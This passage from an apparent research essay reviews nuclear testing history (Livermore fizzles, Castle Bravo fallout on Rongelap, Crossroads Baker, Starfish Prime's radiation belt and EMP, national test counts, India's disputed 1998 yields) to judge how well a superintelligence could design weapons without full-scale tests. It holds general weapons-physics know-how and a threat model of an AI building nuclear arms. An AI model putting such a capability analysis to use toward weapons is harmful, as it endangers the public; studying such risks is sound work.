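The other explanation is that nobody could have known better. Campbell, Diven and colleagues, who were all involved in the Los Alamos programme, write in *Field Testing* that a detonation is necessary to verify the theory behind a device. The computers were certainly very limited. Livermore's IBM 701, which arrived in 1954, had 2,048 words of memory and was twelve times as fast as the machine it replaced. Designers could not run a better simulation of a hydride bomb, and even a better one would have needed an equation of state.

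For Ruth and Ray, the first explanation is more convincing. The designers did not know what the yield would be, but they could have known that the design was a gamble, because Los Alamos had already rejected the idea and their own calculations did not converge. Foster's success also supports this explanation. Two years later, when another failure might have closed the laboratory, he got a new design to work by doing more non-nuclear experiments and leaving more margin, even though the codes were still unreliable. This is only one success, and his design may have been easier to predict, but it suggests that Livermore could have been more careful earlier if it had needed to be.

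This limits what we can infer from the failure rate about a superintelligence that has to work without full-scale tests. It would have little reason to choose a design like Ruth, whose main attraction was that a test could show whether it worked. It could choose a design closer to what was already known and add margin, accepting a heavier or less efficient weapon. Its failure rate might then be much lower than that of designers who were free to experiment, even if it calculated no better than they did.

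Koon's failure is harder to explain away, because testing in the Pacific was expensive, the laboratory's reputation was already poor, and the designers had spent about a year on the calculations. Yet the actual yield was a third of the lowest they had predicted. If the published diagnosis is correct, they had overlooked an effect of the neutrons that every fission explosion releases, and the margin they added for known uncertainties was not enough to prevent the failure.

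## Unexpected effects beyond the explosion itself

Livermore's designers misjudged what would happen inside Koon. Other surprises happened outside the device, sometimes when it had worked as planned. A bomb's makers know what they put into it, but its effects also depend on the wind, the seabed, the upper atmosphere and the Earth's magnetic field, which are far larger than the bomb and which nobody had measured as carefully.

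### What forecasters expected from Bravo

Fallout is radioactive material that an explosion lifts into the air and that later comes down. The task force running the Castle Bravo test had forecast where the fallout would land, but it reached inhabited islands. Kunkle and Ristvet trace the failure mainly to an assumption about the top of the cloud. The bomb's designers also got its yield wrong, but that was not the main reason the fallout reached the islands.

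The assumption came from the Ivy Mike test. Before it, the task force evacuated Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, and afterwards found no contamination there above the natural background. The task force could account for only about 5% of Mike's debris. Many planners concluded that the rest was stuck in the stratosphere, where air gets warmer with height and so hardly mixes with the air below. Dust from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa had stayed there for months. *Castle Bravo revisited* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives a simpler explanation, which is that Mike's fallout blew out over the open sea, while the only monitoring seems to have been on islands.

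For Bravo, forecasters treated the source of the fallout as a cylinder 15 miles wide that ended at the base of the stratosphere, about 60,000 feet up. They assumed that particles fell at 5,000 feet per hour. Anything from the stratosphere would then need at least

60,000 ÷ 5,000 = 12 hours

to land, and by then it would have spread out and lost much of its radioactivity.

They were more careful about the rest of the calculation. They counted 12 hours of fallout, although experience suggested 6, included smaller particles than earlier forecasts had, and allowed for more sideways spreading. They also kept the rule that high-altitude winds must blow away from inhabited islands, even though the task force's weather officer, Elbert Pate, wanted to relax it. But they applied these margins to a cloud of the wrong shape. They had some warning of this, because the scientist who directed the sampling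 aircraft at the Mike test had reported possible fallout from the top of its cloud.

A Navy laboratory tried another method, scaling up the fallout from a 1.1-kiloton surface explosion in Nevada. If distances grow with the cube root of the yield, going to 15 megatons stretches the pattern by a factor of

(15,000 ÷ 1.1)^(1/3) ≈ 24

Even with Bravo's true yield, this method put the inhabited atolls well outside the dangerous area, so a correct yield prediction would not have fixed the forecast.

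Some of the effects people feared never happened. Pate had suggested that a large explosion might set off a typhoon. Alvin Graves, the task force's scientific director, replied that even a moderate rainstorm releases as much energy every second as three atomic bombs. Observers at the Castle tests saw additional high cloud but no lasting change in the weather.

### Why the fallout reached the islands

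Bravo exploded on an artificial islet on Bikini's reef. The fireball carried up about ten million tons of pulverised coral, coated with the radioactive fragments of split nuclei. The cloud rose into the stratosphere, reaching a height of over 115,000 feet. Ten minutes after the explosion, its head was 75 miles across and still growing.

The coral made some of the fallout particles large, up to half a millimetre across on Rongelap, and large particles fall quickly. Fallout reached the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, within five hours. To fall from 60,000 feet in that time, a particle had to average at least 12,000 feet per hour, more than twice the assumed speed.

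The width of the cloud also affected where the fallout landed. Based on winds measured just before the explosion, the centre line of the fallout would pass 45 miles from Rongelap at its closest. Debris from a cloud 15 miles wide would probably have missed the atoll, but the head of the actual cloud grew to about 100 miles wide, so its edge was about 50 miles from the centre, enough to reach Rongelap.

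Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, blamed an unexpected shift in the wind. Kunkle and Ristvet reply that the important upper winds were only about 10 degrees off the forecast, within the normal error. They worked for Los Alamos and a Defense Department agency, so they had a stake in the question, but later measurements support their account of the cloud. In 1956 aircraft flew through the clouds of other megaton surface explosions, where radiation was 5 to 10 times as strong in the head as in the stem.

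The other Castle tests at Bikini help show how much the yield mattered. The table gives the gamma-ray exposure, in roentgens, that a person who stayed on Rongelap would have received from each test.

| Test | Yield (Mt) | Site | Exposure at Rongelap (roentgens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 15 | Reef | 180 |
| Romeo | 11 | Barge | 11 |
| Koon | 0.11 | Island | 6 |
| Union | 6.9 | Barge | 3.4 |
| Yankee | 13.5 | Barge | 1.7 |

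Yankee released almost as much energy as Bravo but exposed Rongelap to about a hundredth as much radiation. Koon, a fizzle on dry land, exposed Rongelap to more than Yankee did. The winds differed from test to test, so the effect of the ground can't be isolated from the table, but yield was clearly a poor guide to fallout. Wellerstein considers a coral reef about the worst place to explode a bomb, because coral breaks easily into pieces heavy enough to fall back quickly.

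Kunkle and Ristvet argue that Bravo would have contaminated the islands even at its predicted yield, since Union's cloud was 45 miles wide after ten minutes. They are probably right about where the fallout would have landed, but a smaller explosion would probably have produced less of it. Most of the radioactive material comes from fission, which supplied about 10 of Bravo's 15 megatons.

### The people under the cloud

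On Rongelap a pale powder settled on the trees and stuck to people's skin. Jabwe, the island's health practitioner, closed the wells and told people not to drink the water.

The task force was slower to react. By 2:50 that afternoon an automatic radiation meter on nearby Rongerik had gone off its scale, but commanders doubted the reading because a survey aircraft had reported clean air in the area. The aircraft had changed its route and never passed near Rongerik. Orders for two more surveys then sat in the command ship's radio room for about 12 hours. A destroyer evacuated Rongelap on the morning of 3 March, two days after the explosion.

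By then the 64 people from Rongelap Island had each received about 130 roentgens. The 18 others fishing at a neighbouring atoll and the 28 American servicemen on Rongerik had each received about 80. The task force's normal limit for its own staff was 3.9 roentgens. Over the next few weeks the Rongelap group developed skin burns, hair loss and abnormal blood counts. Kunkle and Ristvet say the exposure clearly harmed them, especially the children.

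Utirik was about 315 miles from the explosion. Its 154 people received about 17 roentgens before a second destroyer evacuated them on 4 March, and doctors found no immediate symptoms. The task force chose not to evacuate Ailuk, where about 400 people faced an estimated 13 roentgens, although it had two ships available.

The *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat with a crew of 23, was about 85 miles east of the explosion and outside the official exclusion zone. The task force did not know the boat had been contaminated until the story reached the press on 16 March. Radiation from the ash still on board implied an exposure of about 100 roentgens, even though most of the ash had already washed off. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Some American doctors blamed infection and excessive treatment, including dozens of transfusions, rather than radiation itself, though he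 would not have needed the treatment without the fallout.

### Crossroads Baker

Eight years before Bravo, another test at Bikini showed that the material around a bomb can bring its radioactivity straight back down. On 25 July 1946 the United States exploded a bomb of the Nagasaki type 90 feet below the surface of the lagoon, among a fleet of unmanned target ships. Earlier that month, in the Able test, a similar bomb had exploded in the air above the fleet and left so little radioactivity that crews soon went back aboard.

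Able's radioactive material had risen away with the fireball, but much of Baker's stayed in a column of water about a mile high, which collapsed back into the lagoon. A bank of radioactive mist, called the base surge, then rolled outwards over the ships. Physicists later explained that the droplets made the misty air heavier than the surrounding air, so it flowed along the surface almost like a liquid.

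Some scientists had warned that the water would be dangerously radioactive, but the Navy had no proper plan for cleaning a contaminated fleet. Sailors hosed the ships down and scrubbed them with soap and lye, but the contamination clung to paint, rust and wood, and the ships took in radioactive water from the lagoon. Sandblasting could remove a contaminated surface but was impractical for dozens of warships. The ships were also contaminated with plutonium, which the sailors' ordinary radiation meters could not detect.

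The task force stopped trying to clean the ships on 10 August, and the United States cancelled a third test planned for deeper water. The Navy eventually sank most of the surviving ships. It probably could have learned how hard they would be to clean without a nuclear explosion. Reactors were already making the same kinds of radioactive material, and experiments with it on a few painted steel plates could have shown much of the problem.

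### Starfish Prime's radiation belt

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 km above Johnston Island in the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. People in Hawaii knew about it in advance. Smithsonian Magazine's *Going Nuclear Over the Pacific* describes hotels holding rooftop parties and a local headline that read "Good View Likely".

Physicists knew that such an explosion could leave electrons trapped around the Earth. The electrons spiral along magnetic field lines, turn back where the field gets stronger, and drift around the planet until they form a shell, or radiation belt. In 1958 the United States had made weak belts this way with Argus, three explosions of 1 to 2 kilotons above the South Atlantic, and they lasted several weeks.

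Hoerlin (1976), in *United States High-Altitude Test Experiences*, calls the strength and long life of the Starfish belt unexpected. About a tenth of its electrons remained a year later. National Geographic's *Why the US once set off a nuclear bomb in space* quotes David Sibeck of NASA: "It came as a surprise how bad it was".

Ariel, a British-American satellite, was 7,400 km from Johnston Island at the time of the explosion. Four days later it began working only intermittently, because the trapped electrons were ruining its solar cells. Two American satellites, Transit 4B and Traac, stopped transmitting within six weeks. Telstar, a communications satellite launched the day after the test, was also damaged. Hoerlin counts three satellites damaged in orbit, while Discover's *The 50th anniversary of Starfish Prime* gives at least six. Boatman (2022), in *Sixty Years After, Physicists Model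 Electromagnetic Pulse of a Once-Secret Nuclear Test*, gives a third or more of the 24 then in orbit.

The electrons came mostly from radioactive bomb debris, so the strength of the belt depended on where the debris went. Much of it followed the magnetic field down towards the atmosphere. But photographs showed jets of debris crossing the field lines and climbing to about 2,000 km, and Hoerlin thinks these jets probably filled the belt.

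Even after the explosion, physicists struggled to work out how many electrons it had added. Telstar's scientists first thought that the belt had captured nearly all the electrons from the debris, but later estimates were about 5%. Physicists couldn't simply subtract the natural electrons, because nobody had measured them beforehand in part of the region. The natural belts had been discovered only in 1958.

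Hans Bethe had warned in 1957, before an earlier high-altitude test, that he could only "indicate the scale of the phenomena, not the details". After Starfish, NASA objected to more explosions at such heights, and Los Alamos had to give up a small test planned for an altitude of 1,300 km.

### The pulse over Hawaii

Starfish also produced an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio-frequency energy that drives currents through wires and electronics. In Hawaii, almost 900 miles away, the pulse put out some of Oahu's streetlights and probably knocked out a microwave link on Kauai. *Nuclear pulse. I* reports that it also affected burglar alarms and circuit breakers.

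*Discover* also reports widespread telephone outages, but John Malik of Los Alamos, who wrote the chapter on the pulse in Hoerlin's report, says the only telephone problem anyone noted was with the microwave link. He also found no apparent rise in radio or television repairs. Hawaii was fortunate that its equipment still used vacuum tubes and electromechanical switches, which *Nuclear pulse. I* describes as about ten million times hardier than integrated circuits.

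Physicists had expected an electromagnetic pulse ever since the first nuclear explosion, and in the 1950s they blamed it for instrument failures. Baum (2007) recalls in *Reminiscences of High-Power Electromagnetics* that they quickly identified the source, a current of electrons that gamma rays knock out of the air. But they could not reliably calculate the resulting fields. Boatman writes that the pulse from the Starfish test was far larger than theory had suggested.

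The explanation came after the tests. Conrad Longmire of Los Alamos lectured on it in secret around 1963, and the first paper followed about a year later. *Justification and Verification of High-Altitude EMP Theory* (Longmire, 1986) explains the theory using the example of a bomb that emits about 0.3% of its energy as gamma rays. The rays that travel downwards meet little air until they are about 30 km above the ground, where they knock electrons out of atoms, mostly in the direction the rays were already travelling.

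The Earth's magnetic field bends each electron's path into a curve with a radius of about 85 metres. The electron travels about 170 metres before it stops, so it turns through roughly

170 ÷ 85 = 2 radians, or 115 degrees

This bending creates a sideways current, which radiates. The current moves down with the gamma rays at the speed of light, so the waves from successive layers of air reinforce one another. At a fixed delay behind the gamma rays, the electric field *E* changes with distance *z* according to

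∂*E*/∂*z* = −½ *Z*₀ (*J* + *σE*)

where *J* is the sideways current, *σ* is the conductivity of the air and *Z*₀ is a constant of about 377 ohms. The current builds up the pulse, while the conductivity weakens it. Each fast electron frees about 30,000 slow ones, which let the air conduct electricity and absorb some of the wave. The field can still exceed 10,000 volts per metre over large areas of the ground, for less than a microsecond.

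Apart from the gamma rays, almost everything in this calculation describes the weapon's surroundings. Even a perfect model of the warhead would have given the wrong pulse if it had left out the Earth's magnetic field. Longmire stressed that the basic processes were well known and that laboratories had measured the necessary properties of air, so better theory might have predicted the pulse before 1962.

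Longmire checked his theory against two other tests from that year, Kingfish and Bluegill. Los Alamos supplied the gamma-ray output, his company calculated the pulse, and another organisation compared it with the measurements. He reported that the agreement supported the theory, but the detailed comparison is in a classified companion report.

A slower part of the pulse took much longer to model. Starfish pushed the Earth's magnetic field out of a huge bubble for nearly half a minute. Such disturbances can drive currents through long power lines. Palmer Dyal, who led the magnetic measurements, kept the tapes in his garage for four decades and published the data in 2006.

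In 2017 physicists at Livermore began a four-year effort to write a code to simulate this part of the pulse. They had to model a large volume of the atmosphere, because the bomb's X-rays had ionised a patch more than 5,000 miles across. Each run took two or three days on a 10,000-core supercomputer. Boatman calls the result the first model to reproduce the 1962 magnetic readings in three dimensions from first principles, but the physicists still needed Dyal's tapes to check it.

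## How many tests each country needed to reach a thermonuclear weapon

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had thermonuclear weapons by 1962, and China and France had them by 1968. A country's test count is the number it carried out, which may be more than it needed. China carried out far fewer tests than the United States before reaching a thermonuclear weapon, but the difference may not show that theory can replace full-scale tests.

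### Counting the tests

The table counts each country's full-scale tests up to and including its first two-stage explosion of at least a megaton. A two-stage weapon, such as Mike, has a separate fusion stage. The count includes failures and tests made for other purposes, but not the bombs dropped on Japan.

The American figures come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015). The Soviet figures come from the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, which reproduces the official Russian list. The Chinese dates come from Zhang (2024), *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*. UPI's *China says it fires H-bomb* (1967) counted the June 1967 explosion as China's sixth. The British and French figures are the sums of each country's test series. Britain carried out one test in 1952, two in 1953, six in 1956 and six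 in 1957 before Grapple X. France carried out 17 in Algeria and 12 in Polynesia before Canopus.

| Country | First fission test | First two-stage test of a megaton or more | Yield (Mt) | Tests up to and including it | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | 1 November 1952 (Mike) | 10.4 | 31 | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 22 November 1955 | 1.6 | 24 | 6.2 |
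| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 8 November 1957 (Grapple X) | 1.8 | 16 | 5.1 |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 24 August 1968 (Canopus) | 2.6 | 30 | 8.5 |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 17 June 1967 | 3.3 | 6 | 2.7 |

One of the French tests was a safety trial, and leaving it out would give 29.

The megaton threshold is a little arbitrary, although China's weapons ministry used the same one at the time. If smaller two-stage explosions count, Britain's total drops to 10 and China's to 5, and many Chinese experts date their first hydrogen bomb to that fifth test, in December 1966.

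A looser rule would stop counting at the first test of any device containing fusion fuel. That gives 14 tests for the United States (Greenhouse George), 4 for the Soviet Union, 4 for Britain and 3 for China. The Soviet device, which released 400 kilotons in August 1953, was a "layer cake", essentially a fission bomb with fusion fuel added to increase its yield. Under this rule the United States appears to have needed many more tests than the others, but China still has the lowest count.

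### Britain's Grapple series

Winston Churchill and a small group of ministers decided in June 1954 that Britain should build a hydrogen bomb. An international test ban might take effect before its scientists had anything to test, so William Penney, who led the British weapons programme, also wanted a large fission bomb that would still be a formidable deterrent if the thermonuclear design failed.

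Norris (1992), in *Questions on the British H-Bomb*, pieced together what happened next while the records were still secret. He correctly suspected that the second Grapple test in the Pacific was the fallback, but he guessed that the first three tests together released only about 500 kilotons. The yields now available add up to about 1.2 megatons, most of it from the fallback.

The first device, Short Granite, exploded on 15 May 1957. According to *British H-Bomb Detonation (1957)*, this two-stage weapon was predicted to yield about a megaton but released about 300 kilotons. Most of that came from the second stage, so the two-stage principle worked even though the weapon fizzled. The fallback, Orange Herald, yielded about 720 kilotons on 31 May. Purple Granite, a modified version of Short Granite, yielded only about 200 kilotons on 19 June.

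That evening William Cook, who managed the thermonuclear work, told the task force commander, "We haven't got it quite right." The government publicly called the tests a success. It had invited reporters only to the Orange Herald test, and all but one wrote their eyewitness accounts before the explosion to meet the deadline for the Sunday papers.

The scientists changed the design and tried again on 8 November with Grapple X. It yielded 1.8 megatons, when they had expected about one, and went off only 25 miles from a base with some 3,000 men on it. Within six months, the same team had overestimated two yields by a factor of three or more and underestimated another by almost half.

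Five more Grapple tests followed in 1958, including Britain's largest explosion, of about 3 megatons. That summer Britain signed an agreement that gave it access to American weapon designs, so it no longer had to rely on its own.

### China's six tests

Chinese theorists started work on the hydrogen bomb in December 1960, almost four years before China's first nuclear explosion. They began with two ideas that had already failed elsewhere: a layer-cake design from the Soviet Union and one resembling Teller's classical Super. Zhang does not know how China obtained the Soviet design, but one opportunity came in 1958, when Soviet experts helped design a Chinese production line for fusion fuel.

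Calculations ruled out both designs. In simulations, the Super-like design always lost more energy than it gained, as it had in the American ones. The layer cake could be made bigger, but the share of its energy from fusion stayed too low.

The theorists also looked for clues in public sources. With special permission, they borrowed every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from the Beijing library and read through them. They found only one sentence, which credited the hydrogen bomb to a brilliant idea of Edward Teller's without explaining it.

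In September 1965 the physicist Yu Min and more than 50 colleagues went to use computers in Shanghai. They worked in shifts around the clock for about 100 days, and the machines were so unreliable that the physicists checked the results by hand. A programmer once entered 20 times too much fusion fuel by mistake, and the computer calculated a yield of three megatons. The result caused excitement until the others found the error, which drew their attention to how important the density of the fuel was. By early November Yu had worked out how to use a fission explosion to compress the fuel, and the first calculations supported his idea.

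China had exploded only two devices by then, both fission bombs. The central idea therefore came from theory and computing, with little help from China's own full-scale tests.

The designers still wanted to test it, and planned three explosions. The first, in May 1966, was another layer-cake device, tested partly to check calculations that relied on nuclear data from foreign publications. After a separate test of a missile warhead in October, the first two-stage device exploded on 28 December. It was a reduced-yield version designed for about 100 kilotons, and it released 122. Zhang reports that this was more than the calculated value, whereas Caixin Global's *China's 'Father of the H-Bomb' Dies at 93* (2019) says that the data matched the prediction. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the difference was only about 20%.

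The full-yield bomb test was due in October 1967. The designers brought it forward because one of their leaders thought France might test one first, though France turned out to be more than a year behind. The bomb exploded on 17 June and released 3.3 megatons, slightly more than the 1.5 to 3 megatons they had designed it for.

### Why the counts differ

Much of the difference comes from tests that were not for developing weapons. The American list classes six of the first 31 tests as studies of weapons effects, such as the two explosions among the ships at Bikini in 1946. Of the first 24 Soviet tests, one was part of a military exercise and one was an underwater effects test. Without these, the counts are nearly equal, at 25 American tests and 22 Soviet ones.

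Most of the remaining American tests were of fission weapons, which the country wanted anyway. The United States had carried out six tests when President Truman announced in January 1950 that it would develop a hydrogen bomb, and it carried out another 25 from January 1951 up to and including Mike. A country that is also improving its fission weapons will carry out many tests before it reaches a thermonuclear weapon, however quickly its theorists solve the thermonuclear problem.

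Later countries also knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible. The Americans did not know this in 1950, or during the years they spent on the classical Super. Norris points out that the Soviet Union and Britain both benefited from knowing that Mike had worked. The same knowledge gave China's theorists a good reason to keep looking after their first two ideas failed. France had it too, but needed almost as many tests as the United States.

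France was slow partly because it was short of highly enriched uranium until 1967, but it also lacked the right design. Pierre Billaud, a physicist on the French programme, later wrote that his colleague Michel Carayol proposed the correct design in spring 1967 and that the others did not take it seriously enough. He says they changed their minds in the autumn, after a British source hinted that Carayol was right. The Canopus test succeeded less than a year later. If Billaud is right, the hint did more to settle which design would work than the more than 20 tests France had already carried out.

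Spying had less effect on the hydrogen bomb than on the fission bomb. Ord describes Soviet spying on the wartime programmes as a dramatic success, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed the American plutonium design. Klaus Fuchs, the most important spy at Los Alamos, left in 1946 and was in prison before Ulam and Teller came up with their design in 1951. He could pass on only the early ideas, which were mostly wrong. According to some accounts, Fuchs also met a leading Chinese physicist in East Germany in 1959. If he described the classical Super, he may have delayed the Chinese somewhat.

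Anyone with a suitable aircraft can learn about a bomb from its fallout. After the first Soviet test in 1949, American planes collected more than 500 radioactive air samples, which showed scientists that the bomb had used plutonium and roughly when it had exploded. In 1954 the United States let British aircraft sample the clouds from the Castle tests, in return for permission to take part in a British series. Norris thinks the samples may have given British scientists a short cut, and cites Hans Bethe's opinion that fallout could reveal the "key to the whole business", which was how strongly the bomb had compressed its fuel.

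The short cut still left British scientists with years of work. Churchill told President Eisenhower in January 1955 that his experts were confident they had the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but they took almost three more years to get one to work properly. They may have learned from fallout what a successful design had to achieve, but they still had to work out how to achieve it.

Better computers can also help explain why China needed fewer tests than the United States. China's theorists could run calculations in 1965 that the Americans could not have run in 1950. But computing doesn't explain why China needed fewer tests than France, whose atomic energy commission had an IBM Stretch, one of the fastest computers in the world, in the early 1960s.

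### Weapons without any full-scale test

South Africa built six fission bombs in the 1970s and 1980s and never acknowledged testing one. They were uranium gun weapons, like Little Boy, which the United States used without testing first. Engineers drilled test shafts in the Kalahari Desert, but the government abandoned the site in 1977 after Soviet and American satellites spotted it. The government later dismantled the bombs, and President F. W. de Klerk revealed their existence in 1993.

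A possible exception is the double flash that an American satellite detected over the southern oceans on 22 September 1979. Some analysts think it was a nuclear test by Israel, perhaps with South African help, but no government has confirmed this.

The South African bombs would probably have worked, given how well physicists understood the design by then. They are weak evidence about prediction, though, because nobody found out whether they did. The government also needed less certainty than a country planning to fight with its weapons. South Africa planned to reveal the bombs in a crisis, if necessary by exploding one, to persuade Western countries to intervene.

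The Nth Country Experiment tested how far people could get with published information. In 1964 Livermore hired physicists who had just finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapon design. It gave them no access to classified information and told them to design a fission bomb with a militarily useful yield. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it on paper, and the laboratory's experts told them the likely result. The work ended in 1967 with a paper design, which Livermore judged credible.

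Nobody built the bomb, so the verdict was a prediction, although the people who made it had long experience of real tests. Besides using theory, the physicists could read two decades of published measurements, and a laboratory that had done real experiments gave them the results of their imaginary ones.

### Theory as a replacement for tests

Countries that started testing later tended to need fewer tests. Ordering the five countries by their first fission test gives ten pairs of an earlier and a later country, and the later country needed fewer tests in eight of them. But with only five countries, this could easily be luck. Five different numbers can be arranged in 120 orders, and 14 of those fall at least this consistently, so a random order would do so about 12% of the time.

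Even this calculation is too generous, because it treats the countries as independent. China's count was low partly because other countries' explosions had already shown that a hydrogen bomb was possible, and foreign laboratories had published nuclear data that China would otherwise have had to measure. We cannot tell from the counts whether the decline happened because theory was replacing tests or because later countries were using the results of other countries' tests.

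A more useful number may be how often a country's first attempt at a two-stage weapon worked. It worked in the United States, the Soviet Union, France and China, and failed to reach the intended yield only in Britain. Once designers had the right idea, they usually did not need trial and error to make it work. Counting by laboratory adds another failure, because Livermore's first attempt, Koon, also fizzled. Four successes out of six is good for such a complicated device, but it is not close to the reliability a military would want from an untested weapon.

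A device could also work at the first attempt without an accurate prediction of its yield. China's full-yield bomb exceeded the top of its predicted range, even though a smaller version had already been tested successfully. The predictions for Mike and the Soviet device were closer, with yields 4% and about 10% higher than expected.

All five countries had exploded fission devices of the general kind that would set off the fusion stage before they tested a thermonuclear weapon. China, with the shortest record, had carried out four tests before its first two-stage device. The table therefore has no example of a designer starting without any earlier tests, and extending the decline from 31 tests to 6 is a poor guide to what would happen in that case.

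The comparison also includes only countries that succeeded. It would leave out a country that relied on theory, got it wrong and gave up, so it may make relying on theory look easier than it was. India and North Korea are doubtful additions because, although both have announced thermonuclear tests after only a few earlier explosions, outsiders dispute whether those devices worked as claimed.

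## Disputed yields in India, Pakistan and North Korea

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and North Korea tested them six times between 2006 and 2017. Outsiders doubt much of what the three governments said about the results. All the explosions were underground, at sites where foreign scientists could not take samples, so independent estimates of the yields come mainly from seismic waves. Even people who had worked on India's tests later argued publicly about whether its thermonuclear device had worked.

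### Estimating yield from seismic waves

An underground explosion turns a small part of its energy into seismic waves, which stations thousands of kilometres away can record. Seismologists convert the size of these waves into a magnitude *m*, and then estimate the yield *Y*, in kilotons, from

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the rock around the explosion and along the path of the waves. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give *a* = 4.45 and *b* = 0.75 for the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. For Nevada they give *a* = 3.92 and *b* = 0.81. An explosion of magnitude 5.2 at Semipalatinsk would therefore have a yield of

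10^((5.2 − 4.45) / 0.75) = 10 kilotons

In Nevada, the same magnitude would mean

10^((5.2 − 3.92) / 0.81) ≈ 38 kilotons

Nevada is in a tectonically active region, where the rock deep underground absorbs more of the seismic waves, so it takes a larger explosion to produce the same magnitude.

Using the wrong constants once caused a serious misunderstanding. After a 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, some American seismologists applied the Nevada constants to Soviet explosions and got yields of 300 to 500 kilotons. For example, a 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of about 6.1, which the Nevada formula converts into about 470 kilotons. Joint experiments later supported the Soviet figures, as the Indian weapon scientists Sikka, Roy and colleagues (1998) point out in *Update on the yield of May 11-13, 1998 Nuclear Detonations at Pokhran*.

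At a new site both *a* and *Y* are unknown, and a single magnitude is not enough to separate them. A large charge of ordinary explosives could calibrate the site without a nuclear test, because Khalturin and colleagues found no systematic difference in how efficiently well-buried chemical and nuclear explosions produce seismic waves. Neither the Indian nor the Pakistani site had such a calibration when the Norwegian defence researcher Toft (2003) reviewed the evidence in *De kjernefysiske prøvesprengningene i India og Pakistan (1974 og 1998)*.

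### India's claims and the seismic evidence

On 11 May 1998 India exploded three devices simultaneously at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. Its scientists put the yields at 45 kilotons for a thermonuclear device, 15 for a fission bomb and 0.2 for a small experiment. They said they had limited the thermonuclear device's yield to protect a village 5 km away. Its fission trigger was supposed to produce about 15 kilotons and its fusion stage the other 30.

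The US Geological Survey gave the combined explosion a magnitude of 5.2, and an international network gave it 5.0. The American seismologist Terry Wallace estimated a total yield of 10 to 15 kilotons, and Brian Barker and colleagues estimated 9 to 16. Physics Today (1998) reported that scientists at the American weapons laboratories favoured 15 to 25 kilotons.

Sikka and colleagues replied that the true total was about 58 kilotons. They raised the magnitude to 5.4 and argued that *a* should be about 4.05 and *b* about 0.77. The table shows the effect of each change separately.

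| Magnitude | Constants | Yield (kt) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Semipalatinsk | 10 |
| 5.4 | Semipalatinsk | 18 |
| 5.2 | Indian | 31 |
| 5.4 | Indian | 57 |

The Indian scientists had a good case for changing the constants used to convert seismic magnitude to yield, and this change has the larger effect. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic research foundation, also thinks the Semipalatinsk value of *a* is probably too high for India, and recommends 4.0 to 4.25. With *b* at 0.75, magnitudes of 5.0 to 5.2 then give yields of 10 to 40 kilotons. Toft's estimate is 10 to 30 kilotons.

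Sikka and colleagues' case for raising the magnitude is weaker. The two larger devices were in shafts about 1 km apart, on an east–west line. Their waves would have arrived together to the north and south, but slightly out of step to the east and west, where they would have partly cancelled. The team therefore thought that the global average was too low. *The yields of the Indian nuclear tests of 1998* (Douglas, 2001) calls this assumption unjustified. Mainstream's *Nuclear Issues* (2009), though broadly sympathetic to the Indian scientists, concedes that seismologists had not accepted it.

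Comparing the explosion with India's first test, in 1974, avoids the need to know *a*. If the same stations recorded both explosions, then

*m*₁₉₉₈ − *m*₁₉₇₄ = *b* log₁₀(*Y*₁₉₉₈ / *Y*₁₉₇₄)

Sikka and colleagues found that India's 1998 explosion was about 4.5 times as large as its 1974 one. Douglas used 12 stations and got a ratio of about 3, while Toft gives 1.7. The estimate of the 1998 yield also depends on the 1974 yield, which is disputed. India's official figure for 1974 is 12 to 13 kilotons, but one Indian estimate is 8. Douglas's ratio gives a maximum of about 40 kilotons for 1998 if the 1974 yield was 13, and about 25 if it was 8.

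Surface waves, which travel along the outside of the Earth, are less sensitive to local rock, yet the Indian scientists got 58 kilotons from them and Douglas got 15 to 20. Walter, Rodgers and colleagues (2005), in *The May 18, 1998 Indian Nuclear Test Seismograms at station NIL* (the title gives the wrong date), found a reason to distrust both figures. At a station in Pakistan, one kind of surface wave arrived upside down, as if the ground had collapsed inwards rather than exploded. The most likely explanation is that the explosion released stress already stored in the rock, setting off the equivalent of a magnitude 4 earthquake that drowned out the bomb's own surface waves. Howe, Ekström and Richards (2020), in *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses*, refer more generally to the "low quality" of yields estimated from surface waves.

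The total was therefore probably well below 58 kilotons. The fission bomb and the thermonuclear device's fission trigger should together have produced about 30 kilotons. If both worked as announced and the total was 30 or less, the fusion stage contributed almost nothing. But a seismic estimate of the total can't show which device fell short.

India also announced two explosions on 13 May, with a combined yield of 0.8 kilotons. No foreign station detected them. NORSAR thought they could have released at most 0.2 kilotons, even allowing for the sand around them, which muffles seismic waves. Sikka and colleagues objected that Barker's group had calculated the smallest detectable explosion by scaling down from its own low estimate of the 11 May yield. If the 11 May explosion had released 60 kilotons, the smallest detectable explosion would be between 0.1 and 1 kiloton, and the failure to detect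 the 13 May explosions would be much less surprising.

### The argument among Indian scientists

In August 2009 K. Santhanam, who had led the defence research organisation's team at the tests, said the thermonuclear device had been a fizzle. Until then he had publicly supported the official account. He was also arguing that India should not sign the test ban treaty, and a failed device would strengthen the case for keeping the right to test.

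The following month Santhanam set out his evidence in *Pokhran-II thermonuclear test, a failure* (Santhanam, 2009), an article written with Ashok Parthasarathi, a former government science adviser. They wrote that his organisation's seismic sensors, placed in the shafts and up to 2.5 km away, showed a much lower yield than the designers had predicted. The thermonuclear device's shaft and the winch frame above it had also survived, and he thought a successful explosion would have destroyed both.

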